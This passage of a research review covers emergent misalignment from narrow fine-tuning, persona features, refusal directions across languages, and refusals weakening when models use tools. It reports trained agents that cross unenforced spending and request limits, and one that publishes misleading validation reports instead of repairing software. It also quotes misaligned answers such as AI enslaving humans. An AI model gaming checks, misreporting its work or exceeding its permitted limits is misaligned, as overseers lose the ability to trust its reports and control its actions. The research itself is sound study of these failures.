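A classifier scores well if it uses similar circuits for a dog in a photograph and a dog in a sketch, but different circuits for a dog and a horse. The score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on a style left out of training, compared with 0.58 for the best of three activation-based measures. The classifiers ranged from simple MLPs to vision transformers, which probably made them easier to rank, but the activation-based measures had the same advantage. Banerjee and colleagues also proved that the ranking becomes correct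 as they sample more styles, provided that more accurate classifiers have higher alignment. They checked this assumption by experiment. Unlike Huang and colleagues' methods, the score needs no examples from the new style, but it predicts which classifier will do better rather than which answers will be wrong.

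## Harmful advice learned in one field and given in others

A model can carry a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way, from one field to another, much as it can carry a method of addition from one format to another. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow field starts to behave badly in many others.

In 2025, Betley, Warncke and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. They then asked the model eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers 20 per cent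 of the time, compared with 0 per cent before the fine-tuning. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or proposed that AI should enslave humans.

Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and training on the same insecure code didn't either when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model responds to both the content of the examples and the intent they imply. They also distinguish emergent misalignment from weakened refusals, because a model trained to comply with harmful requests didn't become broadly misaligned, and the insecure-code model usually still refused such requests.

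Later experiments mostly use three datasets by Turner and colleagues (2025), which contain bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations for extreme sports. In one example, a novice skateboarder asks which trick to try first and is advised to try a big flight of stairs without protective gear. A judge model usually scores the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it is coherent but scores below 30 for alignment.

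These rates depend heavily on the questions and the model. GPT-4o's rate fell from 20 per cent to 6 per cent on a wider set of 48 questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping training early usually avoided it.

### A direction common to several models

These experiments compare copies of one starting model, each fine-tuned on a different field. If training on medicine and training on finance cause the same internal change, that would help explain why either one leads to bad advice in both fields. But it would be only indirect evidence that a single model uses one mechanism to produce both kinds of bad advice.

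Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such a change in the residual stream:

direction = average activation on misaligned answers − average activation on aligned answers

Adding this direction to the activations of an ordinary model made it misaligned. Removing it from several misaligned models, including ones trained on other data, made them more aligned. The directions from models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8.

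Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that this similarity depends on the data. They used the same method on models trained with more varied datasets, including one of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some of the advice as code without changing its content:

| Starting model | Datasets compared | Average cosine similarity |
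|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

The direction learned from bad medical advice was more similar to the one learned from odd musical tastes than to the one learned from a coded version of the same advice. Part of the shared direction therefore seems to reflect the chat format rather than harm. In Olmo, removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. So there is good evidence that models trained on advice share a direction, but not that a single direction causes all emergent misalignment.

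### Three common attention heads

Two models can have similar activations but produce them with different parts. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared parts in three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct that they had fine-tuned on the medical, financial and sports datasets.

They first found each model's misalignment direction in layer 23. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the starting model, and measured how far this moved the starting model's activity towards that direction. They ranked the 368 heads before layer 23 by this measure. Three heads were in the top five for all three models, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18.

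Each pair of top-five lists has three heads in common and seven distinct heads between them, a Jaccard index of 0.43. Two random lists of five would rarely share even one head. All the top heads were in layers 17 to 22, but random lists drawn from the 96 heads in those layers would still share only about 0.26 heads on average. However, overlap is weak evidence of a common function, as the dispute over names and colours in GPT-2 showed.

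The next test was causal. As each fine-tuned model wrote its answers, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of its own top five heads with what the starting model's heads would have produced for the same text. As a control, they did this with ten random sets of heads from the same layers:

| Misaligned answers | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
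| Top five heads reverted | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads reverted (average) | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The answers stayed at least as coherent as before. The top heads clearly matter in the financial and sports models, but in the medical model their advantage over random heads was only 10.6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.7 to 20.2. Some misalignment remained in every model, so other parts of the models must contribute.

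Finally, Haseeb and Tahir patched the three common heads from one fine-tuned model into another. They measured a model's preference for a prepared misaligned answer over an aligned one as the average log-probability per token it gives the first minus the average it gives the second. Recovery is the share of the lost preference that patching restores, like Desai and Pendharkar's restoration score.

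Reverting the three heads lowered the financial model's preference from 0.013 to −0.107. Using the medical model's heads instead gave −0.037, which recovers 0.070 of the lost 0.120, or 58 per cent (the published figure, which averages over prompts, is 0.59). Across the six pairings of models, recovery ranged from 0.59 to 1.19. The heads are therefore partly interchangeable, at least in their effect on prepared answers.

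This evidence is limited. The reversion and patching experiments used only nine test prompts, with 16 answers to each in the reversion experiment. All three models came from the same starting model, with one training run per field. The medical model wrote all the prepared answers, both aligned and misaligned, so the directions and rankings may partly reflect its style. That bias should make reverting heads most effective in the medical model, but the effect was weakest there, so the bias probably doesn't explain the results for the other two models.

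Haseeb and Tahir also had a model trained on good medical advice, but they didn't use it as a control by ranking its heads or patching them into the other models. So the three heads might be where this model changes whenever someone trains it to give short pieces of advice.

### A persona that was already there

A model fine-tuned to give harmful advice in one field also gives it in many others without any training there, whereas networks that learned two additions, or two copies of English, mostly didn't find a solution that worked for both. One explanation is that the model already has a suitable mechanism and fine-tuning only strengthens it. During pre-training, a language model learns to continue text by many kinds of people and characters. It may therefore have a persona, a consistent pattern of behaviour, for speakers who are reckless or malicious. Strengthening that persona would make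 bad medical advice more likely, which is what the training rewards, but would also affect answers on other topics.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for personas in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder. Like the cross-layer transcoders in the study of five languages, a sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activity down into features, in this case 2.1 million. The researchers compared how active the features were before and after fine-tuning, then tested those whose activity had risen most by adding them to the model's activity or subtracting them from it.

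The strongest feature, called "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them more aligned. Several of the other leading features respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. After Wang and colleagues rewarded reasoning models for incorrect advice, the models' written reasoning also sometimes referred to a persona other than ChatGPT, such as a "bad boy".

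In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million documents from a pre-training dataset for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

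Both teams found the features by comparing models before and after fine-tuning. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the persona before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same reply twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the reply was identical, any difference in the model's activity over its words came from the description. Nadaf did this in four fields, including code, and for each field kept the four directions that captured most of the difference.

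The four sets of directions had an average overlap of 0.513, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.0008 for random directions. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while removing the shared directions from its activity throughout:

| Treatment | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Same, with the persona directions removed during training | 0.0% |
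| Same, with random directions removed during training | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, persona directions added at increasing strength | 0% to 45.4% |

Removing the directions also stopped the model from giving the bad advice in its training data. Its score for giving that advice fell from 0.902 to 0.000, so the experiment didn't separate learning the original bad advice from giving bad advice in other fields. Giving reckless medical advice may already be part of being a reckless speaker, as the persona explanation implies, or removing the directions may prevent a model from learning bad behaviour of any kind. When Nadaf removed the directions after training instead, only 36 per cent of the misalignment disappeared, so the trained model's misalignment doesn't depend entirely on them.

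Nadaf's experiments used a single model that had already been instruction-tuned, so they don't show that the persona came from pre-training. They also failed to reproduce one of the original controls. Versions of the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for versions trained on the same code presented as being for teaching.

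A single persona is also too simple an explanation. Wang and colleagues found that different datasets strengthened different combinations of features and led to different kinds of misbehaviour. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Li and colleagues found that an instruction to be evil affected answers whether or not the question resembled the training data, whereas the effect of fine-tuning faded on less similar questions. This is evidence against fine-tuning switching the model completely to an evil character, though a persona could also be stronger in some contexts than others.

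In a later paper, Soligo and colleagues offered a reason why training would favour a broad change. According to the summary in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), a general tendency to misbehave fits the training data better than a tendency limited to one field, and is more stable. Howe and Wingate's experiment with duplicated vocabularies suggested that a mechanism may also be much easier to share if it exists before the network starts learning the second task.

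### Erosion of earlier safety training

Another explanation is that fine-tuning only wears away what the model learned in safety training. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, which had only learned to predict text, the instruction-tuned model, and a misaligned model made by training the instruction-tuned one on insecure code. The instruction-tuned model gave a low probability to a harmful reply about wanting to kill dangerous people. The base and misaligned models gave it a much higher probability and ranked similar words as likely continuations.

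Giordani then took the average difference in activity between the instruction-tuned and base models on insecure code, and measured where the misaligned model fell along it. The misaligned model was close to the instruction-tuned one in early layers, but drifted towards the base model in deeper layers. One of the main directions that instruction training had changed for insecure code was also very similar to the main direction it had changed for toxic text. If the model's responses to both depend on a shared direction, damage from training on code could affect its behaviour in conversation.

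The drift doesn't show that a misaligned model resembles the base model overall, because a model can move back along one line while also changing in many other ways. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared pre-trained and misaligned models question by question. The models' harmlessness scores had an average correlation of only 0.30 on the two larger sets of questions. Some of that correlation may arise because certain questions invite harmful answers from any model.

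Better evidence that the erosion of safety training isn't the full explanation comes from models that never had any. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. When trained on bad advice, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did. Betley and colleagues found that a base model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers at a high rate, while training on secure code didn't have this effect. However, they had to ask the questions inside a programming task, which makes it harder to tell a misaligned answer from insecure code.

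Changing the pre-training data didn't protect models either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied what models read about AI. It reports that all four of its main models, including one that had been much better behaved beforehand, became misaligned after training on any of the three advice datasets.

The two explanations are compatible. Vetter and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for deception and manipulation and weakened features related to safety and being an assistant. Erosion of safety training may therefore add to the effect in models that have had such training, but the effect can occur without it.

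### Predicting the spread from behaviour

If bad advice in two fields comes from one disposition, its rate in the first field should predict its rate in the second. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) tested this by fine-tuning five models from four families on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then measuring unsafe answers on topics such as cooking, cybersecurity and do-it-yourself repairs. They ran similar tests with sycophancy, here meaning excessive agreement with the user.

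The two rates don't follow a straight line as percentages, because neither can go below 0 or above 100. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore used the probit transform, which turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve. On this scale, 50 per cent is 0, 84 per cent is about 1 standard deviation above the middle, and 16 per cent is about 1 below. They then fitted a line:

probit(rate in the untrained field) = α + β × probit(rate in the trained field)

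Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.8 for medicine and DIY. (These values are invented.) If 84 per cent of a model's medical answers are unsafe, the right-hand side is −0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.3, which corresponds to 62 per cent of its DIY answers. The table adds a line with half the slope:

| Unsafe medical answers | Unsafe DIY answers, β = 0.8 | Unsafe DIY answers, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 10% | 18% |
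| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 84% | 62% | 46% |

For each pair of fields, the five models fell close to a single line, even though they differed in size and design. In all 14 pairs in the main analysis, the line accounted for at least 90 per cent of the variation (R² ≥ 0.9). This somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the learning rates ranged from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻², so some models barely changed and others changed a great deal. Any two measures that both rise with training would tend to follow a line over such a range.

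Fitting the line on four models and predicting the fifth is a harder test, with a median R² of 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. Some models were clear exceptions. For example, OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16 from sports to medicine, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four.

Shorter training, a lower learning rate or more weight decay reduced unsafe answers in other fields mainly by reducing them in the trained field too, so these changes mostly moved a model along the line relating the two. Mukherjee and colleagues found that training only the first three or last three layers could change the line itself. For unsafe advice, training the last three gave a shallower slope in all ten pairs of fields and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model. When OLMo was trained on medicine and tested on extreme sports, the slope was 1.15 for the first three layers, 0.82 for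 the full model and 0.69 for the last three.

A shallower slope therefore reduces the spread only once the model has learned the behaviour well, as in the bottom row of the table. The choice of layers made little difference for sycophancy, which occurred at nearly equal rates in trained and untrained fields.

Mukherjee and colleagues don't know why the layers matter. They also added an unsafe direction to one layer's activity at a time, without changing any weights. This had the strongest effect in the middle layers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. Where an intervention best produces unsafe advice therefore doesn't explain how far training there will spread it.

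### Predicting the spread from activations

The behavioural method is simple, but it requires testing other models in both fields and then testing the new model in the field it was trained in. It could also miss a hidden problem. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that, after some treatments, models pass standard tests but misbehave in particular contexts. Examining the model's internals might reveal a problem that its answers to ordinary questions don't.

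The toxic persona feature is sometimes more active even in models that score 0 per cent on a misalignment test. Wang and colleagues trained models on different mixes of correct and incorrect examples. The feature's activity rose substantially when only 5 per cent of the examples were incorrect, though the models still scored 0 per cent. Misaligned answers appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was incorrect. The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests. That model scored 0 per cent too, but it was more deceptive than a comparison model on other tests.

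Among models trained on different kinds of advice and code, the rise in the feature also separated every aligned model from every misaligned one. But the researchers had chosen and numbered the features using many of the same misaligned models. The feature shows that a model has changed, but it doesn't show which fields the change will affect.

Other measures use activations from before fine-tuning to predict which questions will get the worst answers. Li and colleagues averaged the starting model's activations over the harmful training prompts, then measured how far each new question was from that average. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of the fine-tuned model's answers was −0.73, so closer questions tended to get more harmful answers. Distance had almost no correlation with the harmfulness of the starting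 models' answers.

This correlation is for groups of up to 20 questions, which smooths out much of the variation between individual questions. It also comes from whichever layer gave the best result. In the three advice datasets, closer questions also tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. The insecure-code data didn't have this problem. Distance also didn't predict how answers would change when Li and colleagues reworded a question.

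Zhang and colleagues predicted the alignment scores of a fine-tuned model's answers to individual questions. They measured the activity each question produced along 150 random directions in the model before fine-tuning, then fitted a formula relating these measurements to the scores. The formula explained 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores on questions they had left out of the fitting.

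| What predicts | What it needs | What it predicts | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate in the trained field (Mukherjee and colleagues) | The fine-tuned model, and results from others in both fields | Rate in an untrained field | Median R² of 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy on held-out models |
| Toxic persona feature (Wang and colleagues) | The fine-tuned model and a trained autoencoder | Whether a model is misaligned | Separated all the models compared |
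| Distance from the training prompts (Li and colleagues) | The starting model and the training data | Which questions get worse answers | Rank correlation of −0.73 for groups of questions |
| Activations before fine-tuning (Zhang and colleagues) | The starting model, and later scores for other questions | Score on a single question | R² of 0.2 to 0.5 |

The accuracies aren't comparable because each method predicts something different. Distance from the training prompts is the only method that could give a warning before training. For a developer who already has a fine-tuned model, its behaviour in the trained field is the simplest guide to how often it will misbehave in other fields. None of these studies tests whether an internal measure would improve that forecast.

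Of the predictors, the persona feature comes closest to being a mechanism, because changing it changes the answers, but even it is not a full one. Distance and prompt activations may work as predictors only because similar questions tend to get similar answers.

### Isomorphic fields or a common kind of act

Medicine, finance and extreme sports aren't isomorphic. No one-to-one matching of drugs, doses and symptoms with shares, loans and interest rates preserves the relations between them, although we could match a patient with an investor and a doctor with a financial adviser. Someone who knows which drugs are dangerous to combine can't use that to work out which investments are.

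In all three datasets, a person asks for help with a risky decision and gets a confident reply that plays down the risk. This common pattern is like the schema that students formed from the stories of the general and the firefighter, which left out the details of both stories. A model could use one mechanism to decide what kind of answer to give and separate knowledge of each field to fill in the details. The shared direction and heads are consistent with this, since they affect whether an answer is harmful and needn't contain any knowledge of medicine or finance.

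In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) combined three fields (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising). For each of the 12 combinations, they fine-tuned a model on harmful answers from that combination alone, then tested it on all 12. Misalignment spread more to the same task in another field than to another task in the same field. It also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both can tell the user what to do.

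Some of this may come from the questions rather than the model. A request to summarise a text leaves less room for a harmful answer than a request for advice, and questions with more room did get more misaligned answers. How far the behaviour spreads also depends on surface similarity, such as a shared format, as well as on the kind of act. When Li and colleagues rewrote datasets from advice to code, or from code to advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average. Betley and colleagues found that their insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers when they had to write them as Python code.

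Repairing the models depended much less on the task. Askin and colleagues found that good examples from almost any combination reduced misaligned answers to close to zero, whichever task had caused the misalignment. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, 120 examples of secure code almost completely realigned a model that insecure code had misaligned, and good health advice worked nearly as well.

Askin and colleagues also built an artificial version that comes closer to isomorphic tasks, because the same task rule applies to different material in each domain. Each domain is a set of invented steps with restrictions on which can follow which. A prompt gives a sequence of steps, and a task is a rule for choosing the answer from it, such as taking the last step. An alternative rule, such as taking the first step, stands for misalignment. A small transformer learned the original rule for every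 task, and the researchers then trained it on the alternative rule for one task in one domain.

The alternative rule spread well to the same task in other domains but much less to other tasks, even in similar domains, as we would expect if the model used one mechanism for each task across domains. But every prompt begins with a task label that is the same in all domains. The model could have learned to link this label with the alternative rule, much as Hinton's network could use the relation words common to both families. Giving each domain its own task labels would show whether shared task structure is enough for the rule to spread.

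## Refusals and permission limits in new languages and tasks

Developers want training on safe behaviour to generalise beyond its examples as readily as training on harmful advice does. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) tested whether a model that learns to respect a limit in one kind of work also respects a different limit in another. The model was Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model that did the work by calling software tools.

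### Limits that the software doesn't enforce

Three of the tasks matter most here:

- In API, the model completes computing jobs, either locally or by sending requests to an outside service. It may send only a certain number of requests.
- In Allocation, it spends a resource over several periods, with a limit on the total.
- In Validation, it repairs faulty software and publishes a report that the software passes certain checks. It may not change the checks or publish an out-of-date report.

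The instructions state each limit, but the software lets the model cross it. A violation is "profitable" if it earns more reward than the model could earn within the limit. Shen kept only tasks that the model could complete within the limit and that also allowed a profitable violation.

Shen trained copies of the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes its higher-scoring attempts more likely. Task-trained copies received only the task score. Safety-trained copies also lost a point if they had crossed a limit at any time:

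reward = task score − λ × violation

Here violation is either 1 or 0, and λ was 1, so a violation subtracts 1 from the score. As an invented example, suppose the best permitted result scores 0.7 and a violating result scores 0.9 before the penalty. The penalty lowers the violating result's score to −0.1, which makes the permitted result the better choice. Any λ above 0.2 would also do this.

On Validation, the task-trained copy broke the rules in all 48 attempts. It scored 0.07 on a separate measure of actual repairs, because it had learned to publish misleading reports instead. The safety-trained copy broke no rules and scored 0.81 on the repair measure.

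### From honest reports to spending limits

Shen then tested both copies on Allocation, which neither had trained on. These are the results for 32 new instances:

| | Starting model | Task-trained on Validation | Safety-trained on Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable violations | 32.3% | 45.2% | 27.4% |
| All violations | 62.9% | 74.2% | 62.9% |
| Work done under a wider limit | 0.632 | 0.572 | 0.646 |

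The fall from 45.2 to 27.4 per cent is the difference between two trained copies. Compared with the starting model, the safety-trained copy committed only three fewer profitable violations in 62 attempts, and just as many violations overall. The penalty therefore seems mainly to have stopped training on Validation from making behaviour on Allocation worse. The safety-trained copy did the most work when Shen widened the limit, so the penalty didn't have this effect by making the model reluctant to spend.

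Another copy, safety-trained on API and Allocation, did better with a new kind of limit. In training, one allowance covered all the accounts, while in the test each account had its own. The copy broke the limit in 15 of 96 attempts, compared with 33 for the starting model and 78 for a task-trained copy.

### The same work in four settings

Validation and Allocation have little in common beyond a stated limit and a reward for crossing it. Shen also built a set of isomorphic tasks. In each, the model prepares a product for release while its owner changes the rules, so earlier reports and approvals stop being valid. Descriptions and tool names differ between settings but match one to one, and the calculations and rules stay the same. The table shows how often the copies trained on API and Allocation finished the work without a violation:

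| Setting | Starting model | Task-trained | Safety-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse operations | 77% | 52% | 88% |
| Financial settlement | 56% | 33% | 83% |
| Manufacturing quality | 58% | 35% | 83% |
| Public services | 27% | 33% | 46% |

Safety training helped in all four settings, and here it also improved on the starting model. But the safety-trained copy did much worse in public services than in the warehouse, even though the two tasks had the same structure. The starting model also did worse in public services, so that description may be harder to work with, just as some versions of the Tower of Hanoi are harder for people.

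The safety-trained copy's advantage was smaller when the release work also involved an outside supplier whose permission the owner withdrew and later restored on new terms. With the supplier, safe completion was 56 per cent for the safety-trained copy and 45 per cent for the task-trained one. Without the supplier, the figures were 89 and 53 per cent.

Shen measured only the behaviour of one small model. The safety-trained copy may have learned a general habit of checking the current rules before it acts, or several narrower habits that happen to help in these tasks.

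### Cooperation under new labels and payoffs

Games offer a stricter test, because researchers can write down a game's whole structure as a table of payoffs. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma2-2b-it, another small model, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each cell gives the model's points, then the other player's:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
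|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Model defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The prompts never named the game, and they called the two choices "action1" and "action2". One copy of the model lost points for defecting against a player who had just cooperated. Another copy earned the sum of both players' points.

Tennant and colleagues then tested the copies with new labels, "action3" and "action4", on the same game and four others. The copy trained on the rule against betrayal almost always followed it. The copy trained on combined points cooperated nearly every time, even in a game where defecting could produce a higher total.

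Training rewarded "always cooperate" and "maximise the total" equally, because cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma raises the total from 4 to 6 if the other player cooperates and from 2 to 4 if the other player defects. The model learned "always cooperate", which is the simpler rule.

The model's success with new labels is weak evidence of transfer between isomorphic tasks. Relabelling left the game's structure unchanged, but cooperation still had the lower number, so the model could have relied on the numbering. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the two original labels, the model's behaviour changed, so its strategy depended partly on the labels. *MoralReason* (2025) also argues that the training and test games were too similar to show that the model had learned a general moral principle.

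The story around a game also affects how often models cooperate. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) kept the payoffs fixed and compared a story about business with one about sharing between friends. Using rates reconstructed from published results, it estimates that the story about friends raised cooperation by about 31 percentage points. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that changing the scale of the payoffs also altered cooperation, although in standard theory this doesn't change the game. Neither result comes from training a model with one story and testing it with another, which would be the most direct test of transfer.

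Training on public goods games, in which players decide how much to pay into a common fund that benefits everyone, may teach cooperation more broadly. *The Memory Curse* (2026) trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from one such game. Cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across that game and three others when the prompt included a long history of earlier rounds. *Pedagogical Games* reports that training on numerical games cut harmful actions by up to 35 per cent in unrelated settings. The reduction occurred only with repeated public goods games, not with games in which two players return each other's favours. Tennant and colleagues used a two-player game, so the moral strategies they taught may not transfer far beyond similar games. All these studies measured behaviour rather than mechanisms.

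### Trick questions and disguised requests

Trick questions and harmful requests disguised as harmless ones both have wording that suggests one reading, while the right answer depends on another. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routine Compliance*, tested whether practice with trick questions makes models more alert to disguised requests. One of the trick questions asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. A model that recommends walking has overlooked that the car has to be there to be washed.

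They trained three models on 72,000 examples based on posts from Ruozhiba, a Chinese online community. While a model wrote its answer, a frozen copy of the same model that had seen an explanation of the trick guided its choice of each token. Some models then had ordinary safety training, which included no disguised requests. The table shows the average share of unsafe or controversial responses on three tests, and of harmless requests refused:

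| Training | Strata-Sword | WildJailbreak | SafeDialBench | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 44% | 81% | 61% | 4% |
| Trick questions | 40% | 61% | 57% | 3% |
| Safety | 30% | 74% | 56% | 7% |
| Trick questions, then safety | 20% | 56% | 49% | 8% |

Trick questions alone helped in eight of the nine combinations of model and test, and adding them before safety training helped in all nine. They helped less with a more elaborate safety method, lowering the average rate from 17.4 to 15.1 per cent.

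Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to vigilance, meaning that the model looks past the wording to work out what the user wants, then applies its safety rules. If so, training on trick questions should make models better at identifying the real request. A judge model checked this by reading the reasoning that the models wrote about disguised requests. Among models with safety training, earlier training on trick questions changed how often they identified the real request by between −1.9 and +1.1 percentage points, which could be chance. However, it increased how often a safety rule governed their reasoning before any harmful planning, by 14 to 16 points.

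The models therefore interpreted the requests about equally well with or without the trick questions, but the questions affected whether the models acted on that interpretation. This evidence supports only part of the explanation, and it comes from the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect their internal steps. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't identified a mechanism.

There are also simpler explanations. The training set included 681 safety-related questions, just under 1 per cent of the total, and Wang and colleagues didn't test what happens without them. Their main comparisons can't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the training method. They proved that, in a simplified linear model, this kind of training can limit how far a disguise changes the model's internal representation of a request. But the guarantee covers only disguises that vary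 in the same ways as the training questions, and they didn't measure whether real disguises do.

### Refusal in different languages

Research on refusals has examined mechanisms more directly. A refusal direction is the average difference in a model's activity between harmful and harmless requests, much like the misalignment directions in models trained on bad advice. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) studied these directions in 14 languages. Changing a model's activity along the English direction strongly affected its refusals in other languages, and directions from German, Chinese and Thai had similar effects.

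Most of those languages have plenty of training text. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and tested Qwen2.5-14B. The separation score in the table is higher when the model's activity distinguishes harmful from harmless requests more clearly:

| Language | Complied with harmful requests | Complied after adding the English direction | Separation |
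|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5% | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 25% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 62% | – | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% | 0.065 |

English and Belarusian seem to share much of whatever produces refusals. Adding the English direction also increased refusals in Bashkir and Tajik, but the model still complied with over 40 per cent of harmful requests. Directions from those two languages had no reliable effect in any language, including their own. This is probably because the model barely separates harmful from harmless requests in Bashkir and Tajik, so the average difference between the two kinds of request contains little information about refusal.

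Ivanova's interventions provide causal evidence that the mechanism is partly shared, but only in one model. They don't show how the sharing arose. Finding out would require training a model to refuse in only one language and then testing it in the others. Gaber and colleagues ran this kind of test with invented facts.

### Refusing in chat and refusing to act

Many models can now use tools to send messages, change files or fetch web pages, so when they refuse a request in writing, they also have to refrain from carrying it out. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested this with 2,304 matched prompts and found that refusal in chat didn't reliably carry over to tool use.

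Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight models the same harmful requests in chat and with tools. Refusal rates fell in every model with tools, from 94 to 78 per cent in Gemma-4-12B and from 94 to 10 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. A sizeable part of the drop appeared once the prompt listed the tools, even when the prompt told the model to reply in ordinary prose.

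The models' internal activity still carried information about whether a request was harmful. A direction fitted to chat activity ranked a harmful tool request above a harmless one 76 to 91 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The researchers tested each request with a direction fitted to other requests, so the signal wasn't specific to particular examples.

But the models represented harm somewhat differently in chat and tool use. The harm directions for the two settings had cosine similarities of only 0.22 to 0.71. When Rodríguez and colleagues intervened on neurons in seven of the models, they found that the two settings depend on partly different neurons. They found no consistent split between attention heads.

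Chat and tool use differed most in what the models did after recognizing harm. At the same measured level of harm, a model might refuse in chat but still call a tool. Some of this gap could come from the prompts and scoring, since a judge model identified refusals in chat while the researchers checked for tool calls directly. Still, the results suggest that models use much of the same information about harm in both settings, but that it leads to refusal differently in each.

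Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, tested whether refusal training carries over to requests where the model can use tools. They fine-tuned seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 ordinary requests with helpful answers. None of the examples involved tools. They then gave the models different harmful requests, each with a web page that the model could fetch.

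In three models, the share of harmful requests for which the model fetched a page fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, while the models still fetched pages for at least 95 per cent of harmless requests. In the other four, the training also disrupted ordinary tool use, so the results don't show whether refusal itself carried over. Each model had only one training run.

Before this training, when the models fetched a page for a harmful request, they also wrote a refusal about a third of the time. Whether they fetched a page depended more on what the user wanted to do than on the topic. Replacing the harmful action with neutral wording changed the fetch rate by 19 points, while replacing the topic changed it by 8, although the new wording may have changed other things too.

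Nawal and colleagues also looked for an internal link between the two kinds of refusal. They found each model's direction for written refusals, then pushed its activity along that direction as it decided whether to fetch a page. For the three models with clear training results, the two effects can be compared:

| Model | Change in harmful fetches from the refusal direction | Change from training on written refusals |
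|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | −71 points | −62 points |
| Hermes-3-8B | −33 points | −55 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −6 points | −20 points |

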